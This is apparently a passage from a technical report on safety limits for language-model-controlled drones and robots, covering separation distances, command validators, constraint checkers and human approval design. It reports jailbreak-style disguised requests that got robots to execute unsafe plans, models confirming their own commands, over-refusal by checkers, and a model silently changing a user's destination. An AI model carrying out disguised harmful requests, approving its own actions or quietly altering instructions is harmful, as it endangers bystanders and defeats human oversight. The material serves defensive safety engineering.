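The main difficulty is that the pilot may not be able to see the drone. A drone half a metre wide and 600 metres away looks as small as a one-millimetre mark seen from 1.2 metres away. At a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the pilot has 10 seconds to notice it. Electronic equipment would not reveal it either, because the proposal would ban these drones from transmitting ADS-B Out. Critics cited by DLA Piper call the result a "one-way visibility gap".

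Crewed aircraft also fly in places where the proposal gives drones priority. Under its rules for "shielded" flights, a drone within 50 feet of a structure such as a power line would have right of way and face weaker detect-and-avoid requirements. VAI's *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry's trade association, reports that a small sample of the association's members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures. That figure doesn't count collisions, but it undermines the assumption that this airspace is nearly empty.

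Drone companies answer that detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their positions requires expensive sensors whose safety value is unproven. Many would rather have more crewed aircraft broadcast. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to aircraft owners. Cheaper portable beacons are a possible compromise. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked whether suitable beacons were already available and whether they could warn the pilot of a fault. A pilot who doesn't know the beacon has failed would wrongly expect to have priority over drones.

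*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a more basic problem with the FAA's proposal, which requires the least detection equipment where few people live. The number of people below a drone determines how much harm a crash could do, but it is a poor guide to the chance of meeting another aircraft. Crop-spraying aircraft, for example, fly low over sparsely populated land. CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting one, while encouraging more crewed aircraft to broadcast. This approach fits the evidence better than the FAA's categories, although somebody would first have to map where low-flying aircraft go.

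The FAA has not yet settled the dispute over right of way. The White House wanted a final rule by 1 February 2026, and DroneXL attributes the delay mainly to this dispute. A later report from the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA also missed Congress's deadline of 7 December. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still with the White House office that had been reviewing it since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The main drone industry association wants the FAA to publish the rule immediately, while the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants a revised proposal first.

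## Limits for ground robots and mixed robot teams

A geofence protects people by keeping the drone away from them. That doesn't work for a robot in a workshop or kitchen, where people may stand beside it or take things from its gripper. Its limits have to cover how it behaves near people as well as where it goes.

Designers usually combine several kinds of limit. A keep-out zone, like a drone's exclusion area, is a part of the robot's map that it may not enter, such as a stairwell. Speed and force limits cap how fast the robot moves and how hard it can press or hit. A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects somebody too close. An allowlist names the only actions that the robot's software will accept.

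### How far away a person has to be

Factories have used such limits for years. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots that share a workspace, and makes that specification's formula for the distance between them binding.

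The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot has stopped:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table defines each term, following Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*. In the example, a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. The last three values are assumptions.

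| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot moves while braking | 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
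| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Minimum distance | 1.83 m |

The specification assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second when no sensor measures their speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports that the assumed speed rises to 2 metres per second within half a metre of the robot.

This distance is like the geofence's stopping margin, except that the person is moving too, and in the example the person's movement accounts for most of it. Halving the robot's speed cuts the total to 1.14 metres, mainly because the person has less time to walk. Waiting two seconds for a language model to order the stop would increase it to 6.5 metres, more than many rooms allow. Bricher and Müller add that safety standards require the worst-case reaction time, which can't be guaranteed with a cloud-based model, so the stop has to work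 without the model.

Fast sensors and brakes can make the distance much shorter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres, before adding C and Z_d, for a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. That figure looks too low, because it combines a speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. A robot braking evenly from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres. Engineers should measure the stopping distance at the speed they plan to use.

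### Stopping too often

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer field and stops if the person enters the inner one. A large inner field lets the robot work fast, but it may extend into a walkway, where every passer-by stops the robot. With a smaller inner field, the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder.

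Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, then calculated which scanner field would cause the least lost time. In one cell they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells they tested. The camera system never controlled the robot, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal, so a mistake could produce a bad suggestion but could not switch off the scanner. A language model could help configure a robot's limits in the same way, if it only proposed them and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal.

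Other machines cause needless stops too. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary sensors treat a delivery cart as a person, so a robot arm stops whenever the cart brings it parts. They propose using thermal cameras to distinguish carts from people and allowing carts to come closer. This would help mixed teams of robots, but if the camera mistook a person for a cart, that person could also come closer without stopping the arm.

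### When the robot may touch someone

Some tasks need the person and the robot closer together than the formula allows. The alternative is to let them touch, but only at a speed that won't injure anyone. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* sets out the calculation in ISO/TS 15066, which treats the collision as an impact between two masses and assumes that the person's body absorbs all the energy:

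½ μv² = F² / (2K), so v = F / √(μK)

Here *v* is the highest permitted relative speed, *F* is the force limit for the body part, *K* is that part's stiffness, and μ combines the masses of the person and the robot. With a limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a combined mass of 10 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.28 metres per second. The standard lists limits for 29 regions of the body. It also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a small contact area.

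Bricher and Müller combined the two methods. When a person came within the separation distance, their robot slowed to a speed at which contact would be safe, instead of stopping. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not something a factory could install.

A safe speed also depends on what the robot is holding. The 2025 standard drops the term "collaborative robot" because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, safety around people depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. An arm that can safely bump someone while holding a sponge can't do so while holding a knife. An AI agent may decide what to pick up, but the engineer's risk assessment covers only the objects and tasks the engineer thought of.

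The standard doesn't cover many of the places where people want to use such agents. The part for robot manufacturers, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach. The part on installation, ISO (2025), excludes sites open to the public or to non-working adults, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it also excludes robots on mobile platforms. The distance formula is still a sound starting point for a robot in a home or a shop, but following it there doesn't mean the robot meets the standard.

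### ROSClaw: allowed actions and speed limits

A separation monitor acts on the robot's motion, whatever command caused it. Other checks examine the model's commands before the robot moves. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes software that connects different language models to any robot running ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. Every tool call goes through a validator, a fixed program that allows or blocks it.

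On the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the allowlist let the model send speed commands, set navigation goals and read sensors. It blocked changes to the robot's settings and calls to its other services. The validator rejected commands to move faster than 1 metre per second or rotate faster than 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second, and returned the reason so the model could try again. Without an allowlist, a model could easily get around the speed limit by sending the same movement through another channel or raising the limit itself. An emergency stop worked independently of the agent.

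ROSClaw also logged each attempted command before deciding whether to allow it. Cardenas and colleagues used this log to compare four models on ten prompts that encouraged unsafe behaviour, such as "Go as fast as you can". They repeated each prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on two legged robots. The table shows how often a prompt led to at least one blocked command.

| Model | TurtleBot3, wheeled (100 prompts) | Go2, four-legged (50 prompts) | G1, humanoid (50 prompts) |
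|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 24 | 27 |

None of the blocked commands reached a robot, so someone watching only the robots would have seen them all stay within the limits. They would not have known that one model's commands were blocked nearly five times as often as another's. The models are from early 2026, so their ranking matters less than the size of this difference. Commands were blocked more often on the legged robots, which offer more kinds of action and therefore more ways to break the rules.

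The log can also show when a model is stuck. In 31% of Llama's failed tasks and 4% of Claude's, the model kept sending the same blocked command. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on this, but a designer could add one that stops the robot and alerts a person after a few repeats.

The perfect blocking record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cardenas and colleagues counted a command as unsafe only if the validator blocked it. A harmful command that the rules allowed would not appear in the figures. The validator limits speed but not direction, so a robot moving at a permitted 0.9 metres per second can still hit someone. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 metres of an obstacle, but a person walking towards the robot covers that distance in about a fifth of a second. Cardenas and colleagues say that avoiding collisions needs a separate system.

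Even an independent emergency stop does not make every robot safe. It suits a wheeled robot, which can usually stand still without harming anyone. But a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby, and an arm that stops after trapping a hand may keep it trapped.

### Telling the model the rules or enforcing them

Cardenas and colleagues also tested telling the model its speed limits, which seemed to reduce violations but did not eliminate them. With GPT-5.2, the share of prompts that led to a blocked command fell from 12% to 9%. In ROSA, a similar system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it fell from 22% to 14%.

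*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Arizona State University, separates the two effects more clearly. The researchers simulated a rescue in which a drone finds a victim and a wheeled rover drives there. They ran the same language model through 20 scenarios under four conditions. The last column shows the share of all planned steps that were invalid but still sent to a robot.

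| Condition | Steps that used a real skill correctly | Invalid steps sent to a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model has no list of the robots' skills | 51% | 53% |
| Model has the list and the permitted area | 96% | 23% |
| Model also has the rules on the order of steps | 96% | 23% |
| Same information, and a fixed checker enforces the rules | 96% | 0% |

Information made the plans much better, but more than a fifth of the steps remained invalid. Some were impossible to catch in advance because the facts that made them invalid emerged only during the mission. For example, the victim's position isn't known until the drone finds the victim.

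The checker is ordinary code, and only it can send commands to the robots. Before each step, it confirms that the robot has the requested skill, that the values are valid, that this step comes next and that the robot is in a suitable state. If the step depends on an earlier result, such as the victim's position, the checker also confirms that the result has arrived. Liu and colleagues generate the model's instructions and the checker's rules from the same file, so the two stay consistent.

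Eight of the 20 scenarios contained a deliberate fault. A robot was unavailable in four, the destination was outside the permitted area in two, and the victim's position was missing or corrupted in two. When the model was given the rules but nothing enforced them, all eight invalid steps were sent and six moved a robot. The other two caused no movement only because the navigation software rejected their malformed destinations. A rover sent out of bounds kept driving until the mission's five-minute limit. The checker refused all eight invalid steps and blocked none of the 12 normal missions.

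A second test used a humanoid that loads objects onto a four-legged robot, with software standing in for both machines. Even with full information, 26% of steps were invalid but still sent, and the checker again cut this to zero. To rule out differences between plans, Liu and colleagues then ran identical plans with and without the checker. Without it, nine of 35 steps were invalid and still went through, compared with none when it was used.

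Robot teams need some rules that can't be expressed as limits on individual robots. For example, the four-legged robot must not leave before the humanoid has finished loading it, even if both robots are working perfectly. The checker enforces this rule by tracking the whole job. Two demonstrations with real robots followed the same procedure, but that is too few to estimate its reliability.

More information also changed the kind of mistake the model made. The test command was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which wasn't one of the listed places. Without a list, the model invented a skill. With full information, it silently replaced the helipad with the drop-off point, which was a real place. The second error is harder to notice because the plan contains only real skills and places. Liu and colleagues therefore added a rule against replacing a destination the user named.

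The comparison is convincing evidence about where to put the authority to act, and it agrees with the DroneServer trials, in which the server repeatedly refused forbidden commands from the models. It is weaker evidence about how often a checker will fail. The rescue test had so few steps that the 95% confidence interval for its 0% result extends to 8%, and the same team chose the faults and wrote the checks for them.

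### RoboGuard: writing rules for the room

Both of these checkers use prewritten rules. That works for "stay below 1 metre per second", but "do not harm anyone" requires different things in different rooms. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) presents RoboGuard, which works out what such general rules mean in the robot's current surroundings.

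The designer starts by describing the robot's actions and writing a few rules in plain language. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and the objects in them. A second language model, separate from the one that plans the robot's actions, uses the rules and the map to write specific constraints. It isn't given the user's request, so a cleverly worded request can't make it relax the constraints.

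The constraints are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "never do this" or "do this before that". Suppose the map shows a person in region 3 and the model writes the constraint "never go to region 3". Ordinary software then tests the proposed plan one action at a time. A plan to visit regions 1, 2 and 3 fails at the third action, and RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the constraint.

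Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environments, disguising the requests so that the planning model would accept them. The robot executed unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. RoboGuard did not prevent the robot from completing any of its safe tasks. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings raised the rate of unsafe plans to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 disguised requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none did with it.

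Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. A language model wrote those constraints, so the proof doesn't cover whether they are right. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

A later comparison in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) found more failures. RoboGuard's failure rate was 5.7% on its own 70 requests, and 10% when a smaller model from Google replaced its language model. Every harmful plan that got through did so because of a faulty constraint. For example, when asked to leave an oven running with its door open, RoboGuard's model wrote a constraint that forbade switching the oven off, and the software enforced it as written.

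### What a checker can miss

The hazard may be missing from the robot's map. In one of the real-robot tests, Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore, adding the protective constraint only after the robot detected someone. That was soon enough in this test, but a child behind a sofa might not be on the map until the robot is very close. A checker can block an action when required information is missing, as the Arizona State checker did with the victim's position, but it can't require information about a person nobody knows is there. A robot therefore also needs a separation monitor that responds to anything nearby, even if it isn't on the map.

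Sometimes no rule covers the dangerous action. Taheri and colleagues describe a request to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it in a closet. RoboGuard's constraints forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, which had the same effect. One constraint even required the detector to end up on the closet shelf. Designers can reduce such gaps by writing rules about outcomes ("the detector must keep working") instead of individual actions, provided the robot can tell whether the outcome still holds.

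The hardest actions to check are those that are normally safe. Switching on an oven and opening its door are both ordinary steps, but leaving the oven on with its door open is dangerous. Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard had to distinguish the many requests that use a hammer as a tool from the few that use it as a weapon. An allowlist can't do this because it would have to either ban the hammer or permit both uses. Either another language model, which makes its own errors, or a human approver has to judge the purpose of the whole plan.

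A robot can carry out an action badly even when the decision to allow it was correct. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that their checker does not prevent a failed grasp, which could be dangerous if the object is a pan of hot oil.

### The cost of refusing too much

Most ground robots can safely refuse a doubtful request by standing still. But a robot that often refuses reasonable work is of little use, and its owner has a reason to loosen the limits or turn them off.

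Taheri and colleagues measured this drawback with 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with one harmful one. In the oven example, the instruction also asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter. The correct response was to move the mitt and leave the oven alone. If an instruction was entirely harmful, the robot had to refuse all of it.

RoboGuard handled 16 of the 97 instructions correctly, and SafePlan, another checker, handled 19. They let few harmful plans through on the new set, 9% for RoboGuard and 5% for SafePlan, so most of their failures were refusals of legitimate work or plans that left it incomplete or wrong. Both had done well on RoboGuard's original requests, which were all harmful. A test with only harmful requests cannot reveal these failures, because a checker that refused everything would get a perfect score.

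RuleGraph, a system proposed by Taheri and colleagues, splits an instruction into smaller tasks and judges each in the context of the whole instruction. It removes the harmful tasks, makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, and merges these plans into one that satisfies every rule. It handled 81 of 97 instructions correctly and let no harmful plan through. It also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set. When the researchers instead gave all the rules to a single planning step, the system handled 65 of the 97 correctly and let two harmful plans through.

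These results come from simulation, and Taheri and colleagues wrote the 97 instructions themselves to expose the weakness that RuleGraph addresses. Once RuleGraph has judged a task legitimate, it discards any safety rule that would make the task impossible. This prevents needless refusals, but if the judgement is wrong, RuleGraph may have discarded the rule that would have caught the mistake. It would be safer to keep a few rules that the model cannot remove, such as the separation distance and the speed limit, and let the model choose only among plans that satisfy them.

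## Designing the human approval step

Fixed rules can't check whether a task makes sense. A person who knows which field the farmer meant can stop a drone from surveying the neighbour's, but only if the approval step shows them the right information and the model can't respond to the approval request in their place.

### What the person approves

An operator can approve the whole mission, each change of plan, or each dangerous command. Approving the whole mission suits a job with a known route, because the operator can study the plan before takeoff. If an agent chooses one step at a time, the operator has to approve an area, an altitude range and an end time instead of a route.

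Approving every step gives the closest control, but a survey with 40 turns would produce 40 nearly identical requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" by reflex. To prevent this, it proposes sorting requests much as DroneServer sorts commands, except that those between "allow" and "refuse" go to a person instead of back to the model.

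Most drone jobs need human approval at more than one point. The operator approves the mission before take-off, approves it again if the plan goes outside the agreed limits, and separately approves any dangerous command, such as releasing a load. Swerving two metres around a tree inside the approved area needs no new approval, but flying over a second field or above the agreed height does.

The operator should also see the final version of the plan. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how software turns a request into a goal, a plan, tool calls and finally a command with exact values. It points out that an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. An operator who approves "survey the north field" hasn't approved the corner coordinates the model chose. If the server adjusts a height to keep it within limits, it should do so before the operator looks at the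 plan.

Some agent software lets the person edit a request as well as approve or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A farmer could then lower the survey altitude from 50 metres to 30 without starting again. The automatic checks have to run again after an edit, since 30 metres may be too low to clear a mast.

A rejection can also improve the next plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system that treats the operator's reason for objecting, such as a sudden gust of wind, as a high-priority constraint when the model plans again. An operator can still confirm a plan without noticing what is wrong with it, so the paper goes too far in saying that requiring confirmation "completely" removes the risk of model errors during execution.

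### Who approves, and when one person is not enough

For routine work, the best approver is usually the person who asked for the job, since they know what they meant. A second approver is useful when a mistake could hurt people outside the operation or when the first may be under pressure to finish.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a rule that sets the number of approvals from a risk score, ρ. The score depends on the action, the place, the object, the force involved, the effect on privacy and the current situation. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, divide the scores into three bands. This report added the drone examples in the table to the paper's own.

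| Risk score | Approvals needed | Example from AuthGuard-R | Possible drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ < τ₁ | 1 | Moving along a public corridor | Surveying the farmer's own empty field |
| τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂ | 2 | Entering a restricted area, with an operator and a supervisor approving | Flying close to occupied houses |
| ρ ≥ τ₂ | *t* of *n* authorised people | Disabling a safety interlock or handling hazardous material | Carrying hazardous chemicals over a road |

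Suppose the thresholds are 30 and 70. A survey flight over an empty field scores 20, so it needs only one approval. If workers enter the field and the score rises to 45, the flight needs two.

The model can't reduce the number of approvals by describing an action more mildly, because software converts each command to a standard type before scoring it. A signed policy that the model can't change sets the thresholds. Only one of Chepuri and Srivastava's attack tests concerned the rule for several approvers. They also give no values for the thresholds, so each operator would have to set the scores and thresholds from its own risk assessment.

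A second approval catches more bad plans only if the second person checks the plan independently. If each person misses one bad plan in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in 25. If the second person trusts the first without checking, the pair will still miss one in five. Two people may also make the same mistake if they both rely on a map that shows a false position.

A second approval also takes time. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to take longer than any of the computing. The rule therefore suits decisions made before take-off, and a command to stop or land should never need a second person's approval.

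### What the screen should show

The approver needs enough information to find a mistake without reading a list of coordinates. Each item on the screen should help the approver spot a particular kind of error.

| What the screen shows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Route and geofence over a satellite image | The wrong field, or a leg across a neighbour's land |
| Height above the ground along the route, with obstacles | A route too low for a mast, or a height measured from the wrong reference |
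| Roads, buildings and people below | A crowd or a busy road under the route |
| Differences from the last approved plan | One new leg hidden among many old ones |
| Each automatic check, marked as passed, failed or not run | A doubtful position or an out-of-date map |
| The drone's recent faults and repairs | A drone that should not fly at all |

An approval request can easily leave out the drone's condition. *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-rotor drone that suddenly climbed and nearly crashed after its pilot ignored signs of interference. The pilot landed it manually, and it was grounded for repairs. A few days later, another pilot flew it without the repairs, and it crashed. Nothing about the route would have warned an approver that the drone was unsafe. In the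 paper's survey of drone pilots, emergency responders and members of the public, respondents considered the flight and its surroundings most important for approval, but they also wanted approvers to consider the abilities of the pilot and the drone.

Highlighting changes to a plan saves time, but the whole plan should remain visible. Ten successive changes of 20 metres can move a route 200 metres, even if each looks trivial compared with the previous plan. The screen should therefore also compare the new plan with the one the operator first approved. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that separate camera, telemetry and map views make it hard to follow a fleet, so showing everything on one map also helps.

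Ordinary software should generate the approval screen from the command itself. If the model writes the description, it can leave out the part that matters, either by error or because of planted instructions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers for office tasks such as sending email. The approvers caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software wrote the description from the actual command. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The percentages don't carry over to drone operators because the approvers were not people, but a person can't notice a change that the screen leaves out either.

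### Keeping the approval out of the model's reach

The DroneServer trials showed that a manipulated model can confirm its own commands. Approval therefore has to come through a channel that the model can neither read nor write to, such as the operator's button that Ramos Silva and Burke suggest. A model with read access could copy an approval code, and one with write access could answer for the operator. Typing "yes" in the chat window where the model works does not meet this requirement.

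The approval also has to cover one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues compare this with European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval code to the amount and the recipient, so that changing either makes the code useless. A command server could apply the same principle to a drone in five steps:

1. The model proposes a command, and the server stores it with all its values.
2. The server calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes, and attaches a request number and an expiry time.
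3. Trusted software draws the approval screen from the stored command and shows it to the operator on a channel outside the model's reach.
4. The operator approves, and their device signs the digest with a key that the model can't use.
5. The server confirms that the signature matches, that the approval is unexpired and unused, and that the automatic checks still pass. It then runs the stored command.

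The model cannot resend the command after approval. If it changes the planned altitude from 30 metres to 35, the digest changes and the operator has to approve the new plan. Chepuri and Srivastava apply the same principle to a robot's destination. If the model reads a sign that a room has closed, it can suggest another room, but the robot can go there only under a newly signed mission.

An approval's expiry time should depend on how quickly the situation can change. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres in a minute, so an approval given during flight might last 20 or 30 seconds. Approval of a whole survey can last for the survey's time slot, provided the automatic checks continue throughout the flight.

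Operators may not need a separate phone to approve the agent's actions. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. But that screen protects the operator only as long as the agent can't control it, so a phone or a physical button is still safer if an attacker might take over the whole computer.

The approval feature in existing agent software may not do all this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for running agents and were able to test how closely approvals were tied to actions in eight of them. In four of those eight, the action could change after approval.

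Even a perfect channel enforces only what the person approved. If the operator signs a plan for the wrong field, the server will protect that plan from changes and send the drone there.

### What happens if nobody answers

An unanswered approval request should never count as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI agents in companies. When a request times out, the system ends or holds the action, depending on the organisation's settings. If a machine is already moving, the designer also has to decide what it physically does when an action is ended or held.

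| Situation | Default if nobody answers | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on the ground | Keep the motors off | None |
| Wheeled robot | Stop and wait | It is blocking an emergency exit |
| Robot arm holding something | Stop and keep hold of the object | It has trapped someone and must release the force |
| Multirotor in flight | Hold for a limited time, then return or land | The position is doubtful or another aircraft is approaching |
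| Fixed-wing drone in flight | Circle inside the fence for a limited time, then return | The circle or the route home is no longer safe |

Battery life limits how long a drone can wait:

longest wait = battery time left − time to get home − reserve

A drone with 12 minutes of battery left, a four-minute flight home and a three-minute reserve can wait five minutes for approval. The server should set the request's deadline from this figure and show the operator a countdown. Once the deadline passes, the server should cancel the request so that a late approval can't send a returning drone back out.

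The person who approves the mission should also approve the fallback, while there is time to check the route home and the landing places. Ramos Silva and Burke set their two GPS-guided drones to land if the link failed or the battery ran low. That was suitable for a netted cage but would not be for every site.

The approval system can also fail. Chepuri and Srivastava's design rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid or the checking software has an error, but it approves a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

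### A worked example on a farm

SAUCF, a system from Purdue University and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, applies several of these choices. Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat (2025) designed it for farmers who don't know how to program a drone's route, and tested it in simulation and in the field with a DJI Matrice 300.

The farmer first proves their identity by voice and face, then speaks a request. Software turns the speech into text, and a language model classifies the request as safe or unsafe. If it is safe, GPT-4 extracts the mission details and prompts the farmer for anything missing, such as the field's boundary. It warns the farmer about areas larger than four hectares and requests confirmation before continuing.

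Ordinary route-planning software then calculates the path, rather than the language model, and draws it over a satellite image. The farmer can adjust the plan or cancel it. The system also requires manual confirmation before the motors start, and checks the battery, the satellite fix and the equipment on board. During the flight, the farmer receives live telemetry and can take over by radio. The drone aborts the mission if its battery falls to 30%.

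This order lets the farmer see the finished route instead of the model's account of it, and decide while the drone is on the ground, where waiting is safe. Shah and colleagues do not describe tying the confirmation to the exact route file or giving it an expiry time. Adding both would prevent the drone from using an old approval to fly a route that changed after the map review.

The headline figures are a classification accuracy of 97.5% and a planning time of less than 105 seconds. The accuracy figure comes from a test of 40 commands, half of them unsafe. The model classified 39 correctly and passed one unsafe command as safe. With only 20 unsafe commands in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The project's website, *Secure Agricultural UAS Control Framework*, lists the 97.5% under "command interpretation", but the test measured only whether the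 model classified commands correctly as safe or unsafe, not whether it understood what they asked for. The model classifies commands before any plan exists, so a safe command to monitor the north field could still lead to a route over the wrong field.

Planning took 72.8 seconds on average and the identity check took 32.2, for a total of 105 seconds. The total excludes the time the farmer spent reviewing the route, because timing stopped when the route was ready.

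Shah and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers caught a bad plan, which would have required putting known errors into some plans and counting how many the reviewers rejected. Their results show that the software can produce a route for review and that the drone can follow it with an average error of at most 0.52 metres at each height tested, but they provide no evidence that the review makes the flight safer.

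The identity check rejected all ten people who had not enrolled, but it also rejected two of the ten who had. Background speech and other people in the camera's view caused some of the rejections. A false rejection before take-off is only a nuisance, but during a flight it could keep the right person from acting, so stopping a drone should never require an identity check.

### Taking over by hand

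Manual override lets a person interrupt an approved mission. Like a kill switch, it has to work without the model and the command server, and SAUCF uses the drone's radio controller for this. Ramos Silva and Burke's radio kill switch worked when they tried it on both GPS-guided drones, but they did not test it repeatedly.

An override also has to keep the model from taking control back. If the pilot stops the drone and the model repeats its last command, they will compete for control. The server should therefore reject the model's movement commands until the pilot deliberately hands control back.

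SAUCF is intended to let people fly without much training, but a farmer who has never flown by hand may make an emergency worse by taking the controls. Such operators need simple "pause" and "return" buttons that bypass the model, and a trained pilot within reach if the job may require more than those buttons can do.

### How many requests one person can handle

*GURU* (2026) explains that under current US rules for small drones, one person may not fly or act as observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Companies that want one person to oversee a fleet also face limits on that person's attention.

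Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, each drone sends six approval requests an hour, and each review takes 40 seconds. The person receives 120 requests an hour, which take 80 minutes to review. After an hour of uninterrupted work, they have answered 90 requests and 30 are still waiting, the last of which will wait another 20 minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give a formula for the largest number of vehicles one person can handle:

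fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate alone, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. In the example, each drone needs 40 seconds of attention every 10 minutes, which leaves 560 seconds of neglect time. The fan-out, or the number of drones one person can handle, is 560/40 + 1 = 15.

Fifteen drones is an upper limit, reached only if each request arrives just as the person becomes free. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 seconds with 10 drones and 280 seconds with 14. In the larger fleet, a drone that can safely hold for only two minutes would often have to wait longer than that.

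Gohar and colleagues likewise argue that manual review of flight requests won't scale to the traffic regulators expect. The table compares reviewing every request with three ways to reduce reviewers' workload. The review times and the share of unusual requests are assumptions.

| Arrangement for 20 drones | Attention needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Review each request | 80 minutes per hour | The queue keeps growing |
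| Review requests in batches of five, at 90 seconds per batch | 36 minutes per hour | The first request waits about two minutes for the batch to fill, and a bad one is easier to miss |
| Approve each drone's area in advance, at two minutes each, and review only the one request in ten that falls outside it | 40 minutes before take-off, then 8 minutes per hour | The person doesn't see each route inside the area |
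| Human on the loop | Continuous watching, shared across the fleet | The person has to notice the problem |

Batching approvals suits drones on the ground, which can wait without using their batteries. Approving areas in advance is usually better for a working fleet, because people can make most of the decisions when they aren't in a hurry. This approach depends on automatic checks to keep each drone inside its area. A person should still review dangerous commands one at a time.

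A human on the loop can supervise more drones if the drones seldom need help. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six pilots from the delivery company Wing, which helped run the study. The pilots supervised simulated drones that made deliveries by themselves. They watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause operations. They had about 27 to 31 drones in the air on average in one session and about 76 in the other.

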